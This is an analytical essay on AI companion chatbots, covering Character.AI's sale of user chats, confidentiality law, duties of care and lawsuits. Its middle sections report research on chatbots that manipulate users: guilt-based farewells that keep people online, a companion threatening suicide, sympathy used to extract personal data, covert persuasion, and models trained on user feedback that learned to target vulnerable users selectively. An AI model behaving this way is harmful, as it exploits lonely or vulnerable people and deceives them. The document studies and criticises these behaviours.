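The opening bid comes from a court notice of November 14, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), puts the winning bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash portion, which leaves a little over $7 million in other consideration. *A gyerekek adatain kívül mindent kiárusított a Character.AI* (2026), from the Hungarian site HWSW, treats the full $32 million as cash, which doesn't fit the company's wording. The buyer also gets the app, the brand and the AI models, so none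 of these figures is a price for the chats alone.

The sale is not final. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete both deals around December 31 if the judge approves them.

In its announcement, the company denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and characters, and that no accounts of users under 18 will transfer. Leaving out minors meets one of the states' main demands, but a child's account could still transfer if the child gave a false birth date and the company's age checks didn't catch it.

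The argument about continuity has some weight, because deleting every chat would protect users' privacy but also take away their companions, which is what several of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed feared most. But the argument applies only to people who still use the app. The company reports 12 million current users. Even if all of them were American and had one account each, about nine million of the 21 million American accounts would belong to people who have stopped using the app and gain nothing from a new owner keeping what they confided.

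Character.ai's sale depends on a court order that transfers adult users' chats without their further consent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The company could instead ask these users whether they want their chats to move, and delete the chats of anyone who doesn't answer.

Deleting the chats might not remove them completely. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains its models on users' interactions, and Jones points out that models can retain personal information from their training, which people can sometimes extract. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further in a 2022 case, when it ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models it had built with data improperly collected from children.

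### Training and advertising

Bankruptcy is unusual, but companies also use people's chats in their ordinary business. By early 2026, OpenAI and Google were training models on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, and Anthropic was doing so with users who allowed it. Training seldom exposes any one person's secrets, but few people who confide in a chatbot are thinking about how the company may use what they say to train the next version.

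Some companies use what people say more directly, to choose ads. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads people see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It said it would not use talk about sensitive subjects such as health, religion, sexual orientation and politics. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, matching them partly to the subject of the conversation. It said advertisers would not see the chats and it would not show ads in conversations about subjects such as mental health. Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude.

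Lists of excluded subjects protect people less than they seem to. Someone who confides that they are lonely, newly divorced or behind on the rent may not have mentioned any subject on Meta's list, but advertisers would find all three facts useful. A company that earns money from such details also has a reason to design a chatbot that draws them out.

European law puts more of the burden on the company from the start, because the company needs a legal basis, such as consent, before it can process personal data. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company that makes Replika, €5 million for processing users' data without identifying a valid legal basis, giving them an inadequate privacy notice, and having no effective age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. The authority could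 fine Luka without showing that anyone had leaked or sold what users confided, whereas the American dispute over Character.AI began only once the chats were for sale.

### Should the law treat an AI like a doctor or lawyer?

A duty of confidentiality limits whom a psychiatrist can tell about what a patient confides, and a legal privilege lets the patient keep the conversation out of court. American law generally gives chatbot users neither protection. In 2025 a court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users wrote.

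OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2025 that conversations with an AI should be protected like those with a therapist or lawyer. OpenAI stood to benefit from such protection because it was resisting The New York Times's demands for users' chats, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The best-known legal argument for protecting what people confide comes from *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy. The court reasoned that therapy depends on trust and that patients would hold back without a privilege. Courts would therefore lose little evidence by granting one, because patients would never have said much of it otherwise.

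This reasoning doesn't carry over well to chatbots. Most people in the Elon survey were open with AI, though far fewer had much trust that their conversations were private. Many people already confide without legal protection, so a privilege would keep a great deal of evidence out of court that would exist anyway. Fairness is a stronger argument. Companies sell chatbots that invite people to confide, and some of those chatbots promise secrecy, so the companies should have to keep that promise.

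Critics can also object that doctors and lawyers, in return for their special status, train for years, answer to a professional body and can lose their license. Another objection is that chat logs may be the only record of what a chatbot told someone who came to harm. That problem is manageable if the privilege belongs to the user, as a patient's does, because the user or the family could release the logs. The problem is harder to manage in a criminal case, where the user may be the suspect. Deciding which chats qualify would also be difficult, since people ask the same chatbot about recipes, taxes and grief, often in one conversation.

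A duty of confidentiality would avoid most of these difficulties. The law could forbid companies from selling intimate conversations or using them for advertising without separate consent, and hold any later owner to the same rule, while still letting courts order disclosure. A privilege alone would not have stopped the Character.AI sale, because it only limits disclosure in legal proceedings. The attorneys general are asking for something close to a duty of confidentiality in this case. They want any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and to include conditions that protect users. Creditors would bear part of the cost, because they would recover less from a failed company if its chats were worth less.

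Lawmakers would still have to decide when a company may break a confidence. Therapists can do so to prevent serious harm, and a rule modeled on theirs would probably let a chatbot company alert someone when a user seems suicidal. That might save lives, but it could also silence people like the survey respondent with bipolar disorder, who talks to a chatbot about suicide because it won't tell anyone.

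## When does attachment become a means of manipulation?

Companies gain when users tell a chatbot more, stay longer and pay for upgrades. A user's attachment can encourage all three, but so can a good product. We therefore need a way to distinguish manipulation from care and honest salesmanship.

### A test for manipulation

Manipulation influences people by exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgment, while open persuasion gives them reasons they can examine and reject. To tell the two apart, we can ask whose interest the influence serves, whether the people behind it could openly say what they were doing, and whether it exploits a weakness such as loneliness or a fear of hurting someone.

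The same words from a companion chatbot can be harmless in one conversation and manipulative in another, so a transcript alone may not show whether they are manipulative. Suppose a user says she is visiting her sister for a week, and the chatbot wishes her a good trip and says it will miss her. She enjoys hearing this and leaves, and the company has nothing to hide. Now suppose she says at one in the morning that she needs to sleep, and the chatbot again says it will miss her, because the company has found that these words keep lonely users chatting. The reply now keeps her awake for the company's benefit, and it works because she doesn't want to hurt the chatbot. It would probably stop working if the app added, "We say this because it keeps people like you online."

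None of the three questions is enough by itself to identify manipulation. A shop assistant serves an employer's interest without manipulating anyone, and a doctor may openly frighten a smoker for the smoker's own good. Many researchers emphasize secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward a hidden objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against linking the two too closely. A companion that begs a user to stay is acting openly, but the begging can still exploit the user. A reasonable rule is that influence is manipulative if it exploits a weakness and also either works against the person's interests or depends on concealment.

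### Getting people to reveal more

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment on extracting personal information, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that took one of four approaches. An ordinary chatbot had no special aim, and a direct one kept asking for personal details. A helpful one dealt with the user's request before asking. A friendly one did the same, and also sympathized, told relatable stories about other people and assured users of confidentiality. Software then counted the personal details in each conversation.

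The ordinary chatbot obtained almost no data. The direct and helpful chatbots obtained the most, with no significant difference between them. The friendly one came in between, although the paper's abstract calls social strategies the most effective.

The friendly chatbot had the advantage of arousing less suspicion. People rated it the least risky of the three that sought data and trusted it about as much as the ordinary one. They were also less likely to say they had lied to it. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, 33 of them to the direct or helpful chatbot. The software counted false details along with true ones, so part of those two chatbots' lead may consist of details a data thief couldn't use.

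Participants' comments fit this pattern. One participant who talked to the direct chatbot said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the friendly chatbot, though a few found its stories inauthentic.

By the test above, the friendly chatbot was manipulative. It served whoever wanted the data, it could not have told people that its sympathy was a way to get that data, and it relied on their habit of answering kindness with openness. The direct chatbot was intrusive, but people could see what it was doing, and many protected themselves.

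The participants had one short conversation each, so they had no time to become attached. They mostly revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income. Being asked in conversation also seems to matter a great deal, whatever the tone. More than 90% of people who talked to one of the data-seeking chatbots revealed something about themselves, compared with 24% of those whom Zhan and colleagues offered a form to fill in for a more personalized chat.

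### Saying goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot when they could just close the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in between 12% and 23% of conversations across three sets of chats, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. The company's software can detect from a farewell that a user is about to leave, at a moment when politeness makes leaving a little awkward.

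The researchers had GPT-4o play users of six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers then judged the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation. The abstract describes "1,200 real farewells", but the users were simulated, and the 37.4% figure excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the figure to 31%.

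About a third of the replies counted as manipulative suggested that the user was leaving too soon, a mild remark that friends often make to each other. Others were harder to excuse, such as roleplay in which the chatbot physically stopped the user from leaving.

To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie before saying goodbye. Each person then received one of six replies at random and could leave or keep talking.

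| Jessie's reply | Average messages sent afterward | Average seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 |
| "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

The paper reports that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. But hardly anyone wrote back after a neutral goodbye, so even the most effective reply added only a little over three messages and about 80 seconds.

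Curiosity explained much of that reply's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but guilt and enjoyment explained none. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued, and in three quarters of them people repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Some of the extra messages were therefore further attempts to leave.

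The needy plea was the least effective of the five, but nobody was attached to Jessie, so this result doesn't show whether attachment affects retention. In another experiment, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, but ten extra minutes are too few to form a relationship. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt usually depends on an established bond, so a needy plea might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

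Only the cruder tactics may drive customers away. When other participants read one of these replies and imagined receiving it, the needy and controlling replies made them more inclined to quit the app. Replies that promised one more thing did not, although they had kept people on the app longest. A company that tracks only complaints and cancellations would have no reason to remove that tactic.

### When the user is attached

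In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had a bond with an AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The participants were apparently the same group as in Chen and Hiniker's study of how AI romances begin and end.

Some companions escalated the relationship themselves. One ended an essay by thanking "my human partner", and when the user asked what that meant, it invited her into a romance. Others expressed needs that the user tried to meet. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. Another companion kept asking a woman whether she really loved it, no matter how often she swore she did. These users responded to neediness with care, unlike many of the strangers who talked to Jessie.

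Some users found it hard to leave their AI companions. One woman said her farewell conversation with her Replika "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. When another woman tried to break up with a possessive companion on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

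A user had based that character on a figure in a book who had a mental illness, so the model may have been playing the part it was given. The company may never have wanted such a threat, but nothing stopped it from reaching her. The link to revenue was more direct for a woman whose companion would block her during arguments. Winning it back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

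Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that exploit people's urge to build and tend relationships to serve the product's interest instead of the users' own. They say that companies design companions to retain users, but they interviewed users rather than designers. A model trained to be engaging could produce the same behavior without anyone planning it. In one counterexample from the interviews, a woman said she wanted to go out and talk to people, and her Replika agreed that this might be good for her, though it added that she would always have it. Because the study relies on moments that 16 people chose to describe, we can't tell how common either kind of reply is.

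In January 2025 the campaign groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project made similar accusations in a complaint asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Replika. They alleged that its marketing misled vulnerable people and that its design encouraged emotional dependence. Among other things, they said the app sent very intimate messages early on and promoted paid upgrades at emotionally or sexually charged moments.

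Those are allegations, but investigators could check the one about upgrades fairly easily by comparing the timing of the offers with what users had just written. If the offers clustered around distress or arousal, it would be hard to explain them as a service to the user.

### Changing what people believe

A company could also use a trusted chatbot to influence opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters. After four weeks getting used to an AI assistant, some participants spent eight weeks with a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used the ordinary assistant throughout, and some of them then had a single conversation with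 a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale combining three questions, the covert effect was just detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert version had few chances to persuade people, since it raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because even among those who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is also much less persuasive than a full discussion. Participants assigned to the covert version were slightly more likely than others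 to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

This is reassuring about one kind of political manipulation, but it shows little about attached users. The researchers paid people to use a general assistant for four weeks, on tasks like planning trips and checking facts, which is a poor proxy for friendship. People who trusted the assistant beforehand shifted more than those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference was not significant.

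A companion would also have more opportunities to influence people. People rarely bring up basic income, but they often talk to companions about partners, relatives and money. In another test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly took a favorable view of it with half of them. Those participants' views of social media became 0.17 standard deviations more favorable, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This suggests that a hidden slant can have some effect when the conversation is already about the subject. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term.

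The 21-point shift shows that influence can be large without being secret. If people changed their minds because they found the arguments convincing, the chatbot persuaded them without manipulating them. But an attached user might agree to avoid disappointing their AI companion. If the company relied on that for its own ends, it would be manipulating the user, even though the chatbot argued openly.

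### Are people easier to persuade when they feel close?

To find out when attachment becomes a means of manipulation, researchers would have to vary how close people feel to an AI, keep the arguments the same, and measure how much people are persuaded. The most similar experiments vary something related to closeness, such as small talk or warmth.

Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had people talk with one AI agent that tried to persuade them while a second agent listened and was either persuaded or not. People's attitudes changed most when the second agent was persuaded and an icebreaker had come first. Rapport from the icebreaker may have helped, but it had only minutes to form, and the main finding was about conformity.

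Reviews of research on warmth reach different conclusions. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), chatbots that seem warm and competent are better at persuading people to donate to charity, and warmth makes people more likely to accept an AI's answer when they are unsure. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls the findings on warmth mixed, but cites a worrying result from Takayanagi and colleagues: people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

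A chatbot that acts like a companion can also put people off. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people found chatbots that did so slightly less likable than those that did not, and had less confidence in their competence. Claims about having a relationship with the user were particularly harmful to these impressions. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), changing the personality a chatbot expressed affected how competent it seemed but had no significant overall effect on how much people trusted it. These results may reflect strangers' distrust of unearned intimacy, and they don't show how someone would respond to a chatbot that had been their companion for two years.

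The month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues comes closer, because it varied how strongly a model encouraged a relationship with the user. By the end, people who had used the friendlier versions scored about 5 points higher out of 100 on the belief that AI systems are really conscious. A single session had no such effect a month later. The result shows that a month of friendly conversation can change a belief, though this belief was about AI itself and the change didn't come from argument. Believing that AI is conscious might also make a companion's pleas harder to ignore.

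A company could use what people confide to decide how to persuade them. *Tailored to you* describes research by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence on outcomes such as willingness to pay. It also describes a study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which personalizing political arguments made only a small difference. Confidences might therefore be more useful for selling than for changing votes, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

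Researchers could test the effect of closeness directly with a fairly harmless experiment. They could ask people with a long-standing AI companion to divide a small donation between two equally good charities. Either their own companion or an unfamiliar chatbot would recommend one of the charities, using the same words. If people followed their companion's recommendation more often, the extra influence would come from closeness, since the argument was identical.

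### Does manipulation require intent?

A companion AI model could learn to produce lines like "Please don't leave, I need you!" because they kept people talking, even if nobody at the company wrote them. People disagree about whether this counts as manipulation, and legislators who want to ban manipulative AI have to take a position on it.

One view is that manipulation requires intent. We don't normally say that a crying baby manipulates its parents, even though it gets them out of bed by upsetting them. Without this requirement, any chance remark that charmed a user into staying online might count as manipulation. Some researchers keep the requirement but define intent so that a machine can meet it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* discusses a proposal that a system intends a behavior if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. This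 definition would distinguish a chance remark from a systematic pattern without requiring the system to think as a person does.

The other answer is that incentives are enough. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate factors. If a system's reward depends on what people do, and it can easily influence them, it will often have an incentive to change them.

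*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained to get approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Real users might respond differently from simulated ones, but the experiment shows that training can produce selective manipulation that nobody requested and that tests on typical users could easily miss.

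Ordinary training may push models slightly in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect people's preferences from single conversations, which is when a relationship-seeking model is most appealing. They also had a language model rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale, and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost a point a year. This increase fits their explanation, although companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

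The second answer is a more convincing account of what happens to the user. A lonely person who stays up because a chatbot has learned to sound hurt loses the same sleep whether or not anyone planned it. Intent matters more for blame, since a company that rewards engagement without foreseeing the result has been careless, which is less bad than setting out to exploit people. But the company can read its chatbot's replies to goodbyes and measure how long people stay afterward. Once it knows that pleading keeps lonely users online, it can no longer excuse leaving the pleading in as carelessness.

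## Does attachment create a duty of care?

A company that knowingly leaves a harmful design in place deserves blame, but a user who wants compensation usually has to show that the company owed them a duty. The most common is the duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to someone. Drivers owe it to pedestrians they have never met, so it doesn't depend on affection. Still, a user's attachment to a chatbot might mean the company owes them more than it would owe anyone else.

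### The argument in steps

The argument for a duty of care to attached users is that the company invites people to rely on its chatbot, can see signs of distress in what they write, can foresee that some of them will come to harm, and profits from their attachment. On this view, the company must take reasonable care to protect them.

Companion apps clearly invite reliance. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children's safety, describes companion chatbots as "marketed specifically to provide users with emotional support". That description fits Replika better than ChatGPT, but a company can invite reliance without advertising it, for example by building a chatbot that remembers a user's bad week and asks about it. Reliance already matters in law. A hotel with no obligation to hire a lifeguard may still be liable if it hires one who falls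 asleep, because guests went into the water trusting that someone was watching.

The company receives everything a user types, so it can see some signs of distress. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to a statement by legislators on the California State Senate website, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. No court has confirmed that count, but if it is roughly right, very simple software would have detected it. Other cases are harder, because novelists and nurses also write about suicide, and a lonely person may never use an alarming word. The company can therefore detect repeated, explicit signs of danger, but it can't identify every unhappy user.

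A company can foresee that its product will harm someone without knowing whom, just as a hotel can foresee an accident at an unfenced pool even if most guests enjoy swimming. Harm from friendlier chatbots could therefore be foreseeable even though they had almost no effect on average well-being in the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues. Companies may also have had specific warnings. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that Google's own staff had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" of chatbots, and that Google had declined to release an earlier model, citing its safety policies. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida described these allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but it had to assume they were true because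 the defendants were trying to end the case before anyone tested the evidence.

Garcia also alleged that the company collected her son's subscription fees and used what he wrote to hold his attention and gather more data. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first, to "improve re-engagement and user retention". But profit alone can't create a duty of care. A bookshop that profits from its customers' love of novels doesn't have to look after those customers, and a volunteer driver must be as careful as a paid one. Profit matters more for deciding who should pay for precautions, and it is a reason to doubt that companies will take them unprompted.

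The case for a duty of care therefore rests mainly on foreseeable harm that the company can reduce. The case is stronger when the company encourages people to rely on its chatbot, since people who trust a chatbot in a crisis may not look for help elsewhere.

### What attachment adds

A well-known formula helps to show where attachment comes in. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

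*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a company plans to shut down a companion character. A month's notice would cost $5 per user, and a sudden shutdown could cause a breakdown, a loss we value at $100,000. If a casual user has a one in 100,000 chance of a breakdown, the expected loss is $1, and the company can reasonably skip the notice. If an attached user has a one in 100 chance, the expected loss is $1,000, and skipping the notice would be careless.

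The figures are invented, and courts rarely make this calculation, but the example shows that attachment can change what reasonable care requires without creating the duty. Attachment can also make a precaution more burdensome. Locking a user out after an hour would barely inconvenience someone asking about recipes, but it could hurt someone whose main comfort is their AI companion.

The duty doesn't require attachment either. The survey respondent who vents suicidal feelings to a chatbot but feels no relationship with it needs as much care in a crisis as someone who calls it a partner. A contented user with a strong attachment may need no special protection until the company changes the product or tries to exploit the bond.

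### Four legal models

Ordinary negligence is the simplest model. A claimant must show that the company owed a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that they owed no duty because they had no special relationship with the boy. His mother conceded that they never had physical custody of him, and the court noted that she cited no authority for basing a duty on their control of the app. But it ruled that she had alleged a duty on another basis, which was that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. The boy had allegedly written that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters, but the ruling on duty didn't depend on his attachment.

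Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that a defective product caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Many states also require evidence that a safer design was feasible. Courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products, but the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed Garcia's product claims so far as they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, no way to exclude indecent content, and characters that wrote "Uhm" and appeared to be typing.

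That distinction works well for age checks but less well for human mannerisms, because "Uhm" is both a design choice and something the chatbot says. The court relied partly on a case in which Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver. In that case, the meaning of the words on the screen didn't matter. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations with the chatbot "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". But almost any conversation with a chatbot is possible only because of its design, so this reasoning could turn most complaints about words into complaints about design.

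A special relationship between a chatbot company and its users would create a broader duty. People don't ordinarily have to rescue a stranger from a danger they did not create, but hospitals must protect patients in their custody. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must also take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. If similar duties applied to chatbot companies, they would have to help a user whose suicidal thoughts had nothing to do with the chatbot, and perhaps warn other people about a dangerous user. In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

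The comparison with therapy fits only some products. A therapist has training, knows the patient and can arrange treatment, whereas a companion app may have millions of users, some identified only by invented names. Attachment doesn't make up for these differences, because therapists owe the same duty to patients who dislike them. The comparison is fairest when a company offers a character as a therapist. Garcia alleged that Character.AI did this and that her son talked to a character described as a licensed therapist.

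The strictest option is a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which requires people such as trustees and lawyers to put another person's interests first in the matters that person has entrusted to them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued since the mid-2010s that companies holding people's personal data should be "information fiduciaries". Such a duty would forbid an AI companion company from using a customer's confided fear of abandonment to keep them subscribed, even if the customer suffered no illness or financial loss that a court could measure.

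Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in 2019, partly because directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when users give up more attention and data. Lawyers and doctors also work in businesses that need to make money, so this conflict doesn't rule out a duty to users. But full loyalty would sometimes oblige a company to tell its best customers to use the product less. A narrower duty that only forbade companies to use people's confidences or attachment against their interests would be easier to apply. Attachment matters most to this narrower duty, because it is what the company would be exploiting.

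The best arrangement is probably ordinary negligence for all users, with this narrow duty of loyalty added for services that invite people to confide. A special relationship should apply only to products that companies present as therapy.

### Objections and replies

Adults are entitled to form relationships that other people think are bad for them. A duty of care need not take that freedom away, any more than a ski resort's duty forbids skiing. It would require companies to give honest information and respond competently to emergencies, but it should not let them limit an adult's conversations merely because they seem excessive. Children have a weaker claim to be left alone because they are less able to judge the risks, but adults can also be unable to judge them. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges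 that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

It is also difficult to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death or breakdown. People often turn to chatbots because they are already unwell, and American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, with some exceptions. One suit against OpenAI concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three ChatGPT sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026). The repeated words show what the conversations were about, but they don't establish how the conversations affected him, and his death could have had a cause that nobody discovered.

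Doubt about causation is a good reason for courts to examine each claim carefully, but a weaker reason to reject the duty. Companies should provide crisis referrals whether or not anyone can prove that a missing one caused a death, and a regulator can enforce that rule before anyone is hurt. Chat logs also give courts a fuller record of the alleged influence than they would have in a case about a cruel friend, although courts can't tell from the logs what the person would have done without that influence.

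Character.AI's maker argued that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, barred all of Garcia's claims. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* says that a "mountain" of earlier cases supports this argument. In those cases, courts dismissed negligence and product liability claims over films, games and other media, including claims that speech had led a child to suicide.

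The court agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. It drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI decides what to remove from a website. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the court's analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes the ruling.

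The critics have a point, because users read a chatbot's replies for their meaning, whether or not a person chose the words. But treating the output as speech wouldn't protect everything the company does, since age checks and the sale of users' data have little to do with anyone's message. Rules about flattery or declarations of love are much more open to constitutional challenge, because they restrict what the chatbot can say.

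Monitoring users for distress reduces their privacy, and false alarms make this worse. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a company's million users is in serious danger. A detector that catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 people who are in danger and 9,990 who are not. Only about one in twelve alarms would be correct. If a stranger read the conversation after each alarm, thousands of people who were not in danger would lose their privacy, and others would stop confiding.

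The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the response. Showing someone a crisis number does little harm, but calling the police or a relative can do a great deal. A duty of care should therefore require stronger evidence for more intrusive responses. Companies could also run the detector automatically, without letting employees read the chats or keeping a permanent list of flagged users.

A duty could also lead companies to withdraw support from people who need it. A company that fears lawsuits might have its chatbot end every conversation about suicide with a phone number and nothing more. It might also exclude whole groups. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta and Character.AI barred minors from their chatbots. The bans may protect many children, but a child who relied on a chatbot for comfort would lose it, and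 others may move to apps with fewer safeguards.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by treating abrupt withdrawal as a possible failure of care. Doctors can stop treating a patient, but they generally have to give notice and time to find someone else. The law could also protect a company that makes a reasonable attempt to help, even if the attempt fails. Neither measure would stop a company from refusing vulnerable users at the start. That problem is hard to solve because a company forced to provide emotional support would probably do it poorly.

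### What the courts have decided

The *Garcia* ruling of May 2025 let most of the claims go ahead, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. The court dismissed the mother's claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was not directed at her. The court was deciding whether the allegations, if true, could support a case. Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the companies had been careless or whether the chatbot had contributed to the death. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though their judges may find it persuasive.

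The claims against OpenAI are still allegations too. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending lawsuits in June, when Florida became the first state to sue the company. In October, Tech Justice Law filed three more in San Francisco, where it expects them to join a coordinated group of ChatGPT product liability cases. One is over Habib's death, and the other two are on behalf of users who say months of conversations with ChatGPT led to psychosis. The claims include negligence, product liability and invasion of privacy. At the start of December, the families were still fighting in court over whether OpenAI could be held responsible.

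Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, filed on January 8, 2026, was the first state suit over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The suit relies on consumer protection and data laws rather than negligence. Unusually, it treats users' confiding in the chatbot as part of the wrong. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, the complaint says the technology "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions".

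Kentucky is asking for a court order to stop further deceptive practices and, according to Legal Reader, penalties of at least $2,000 per violation. Character.AI replied that safety was its highest priority and that it had gone further than the law required by ending open-ended chats for American users under 18. The company's bankruptcy may make any penalty hard to collect.

### What the statutes require

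No U.S. federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group wants Congress to create a duty of care to minors, with safety evaluations and published results. Some states have already acted. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) lists Connecticut as the seventh state with a law on companion chatbots.

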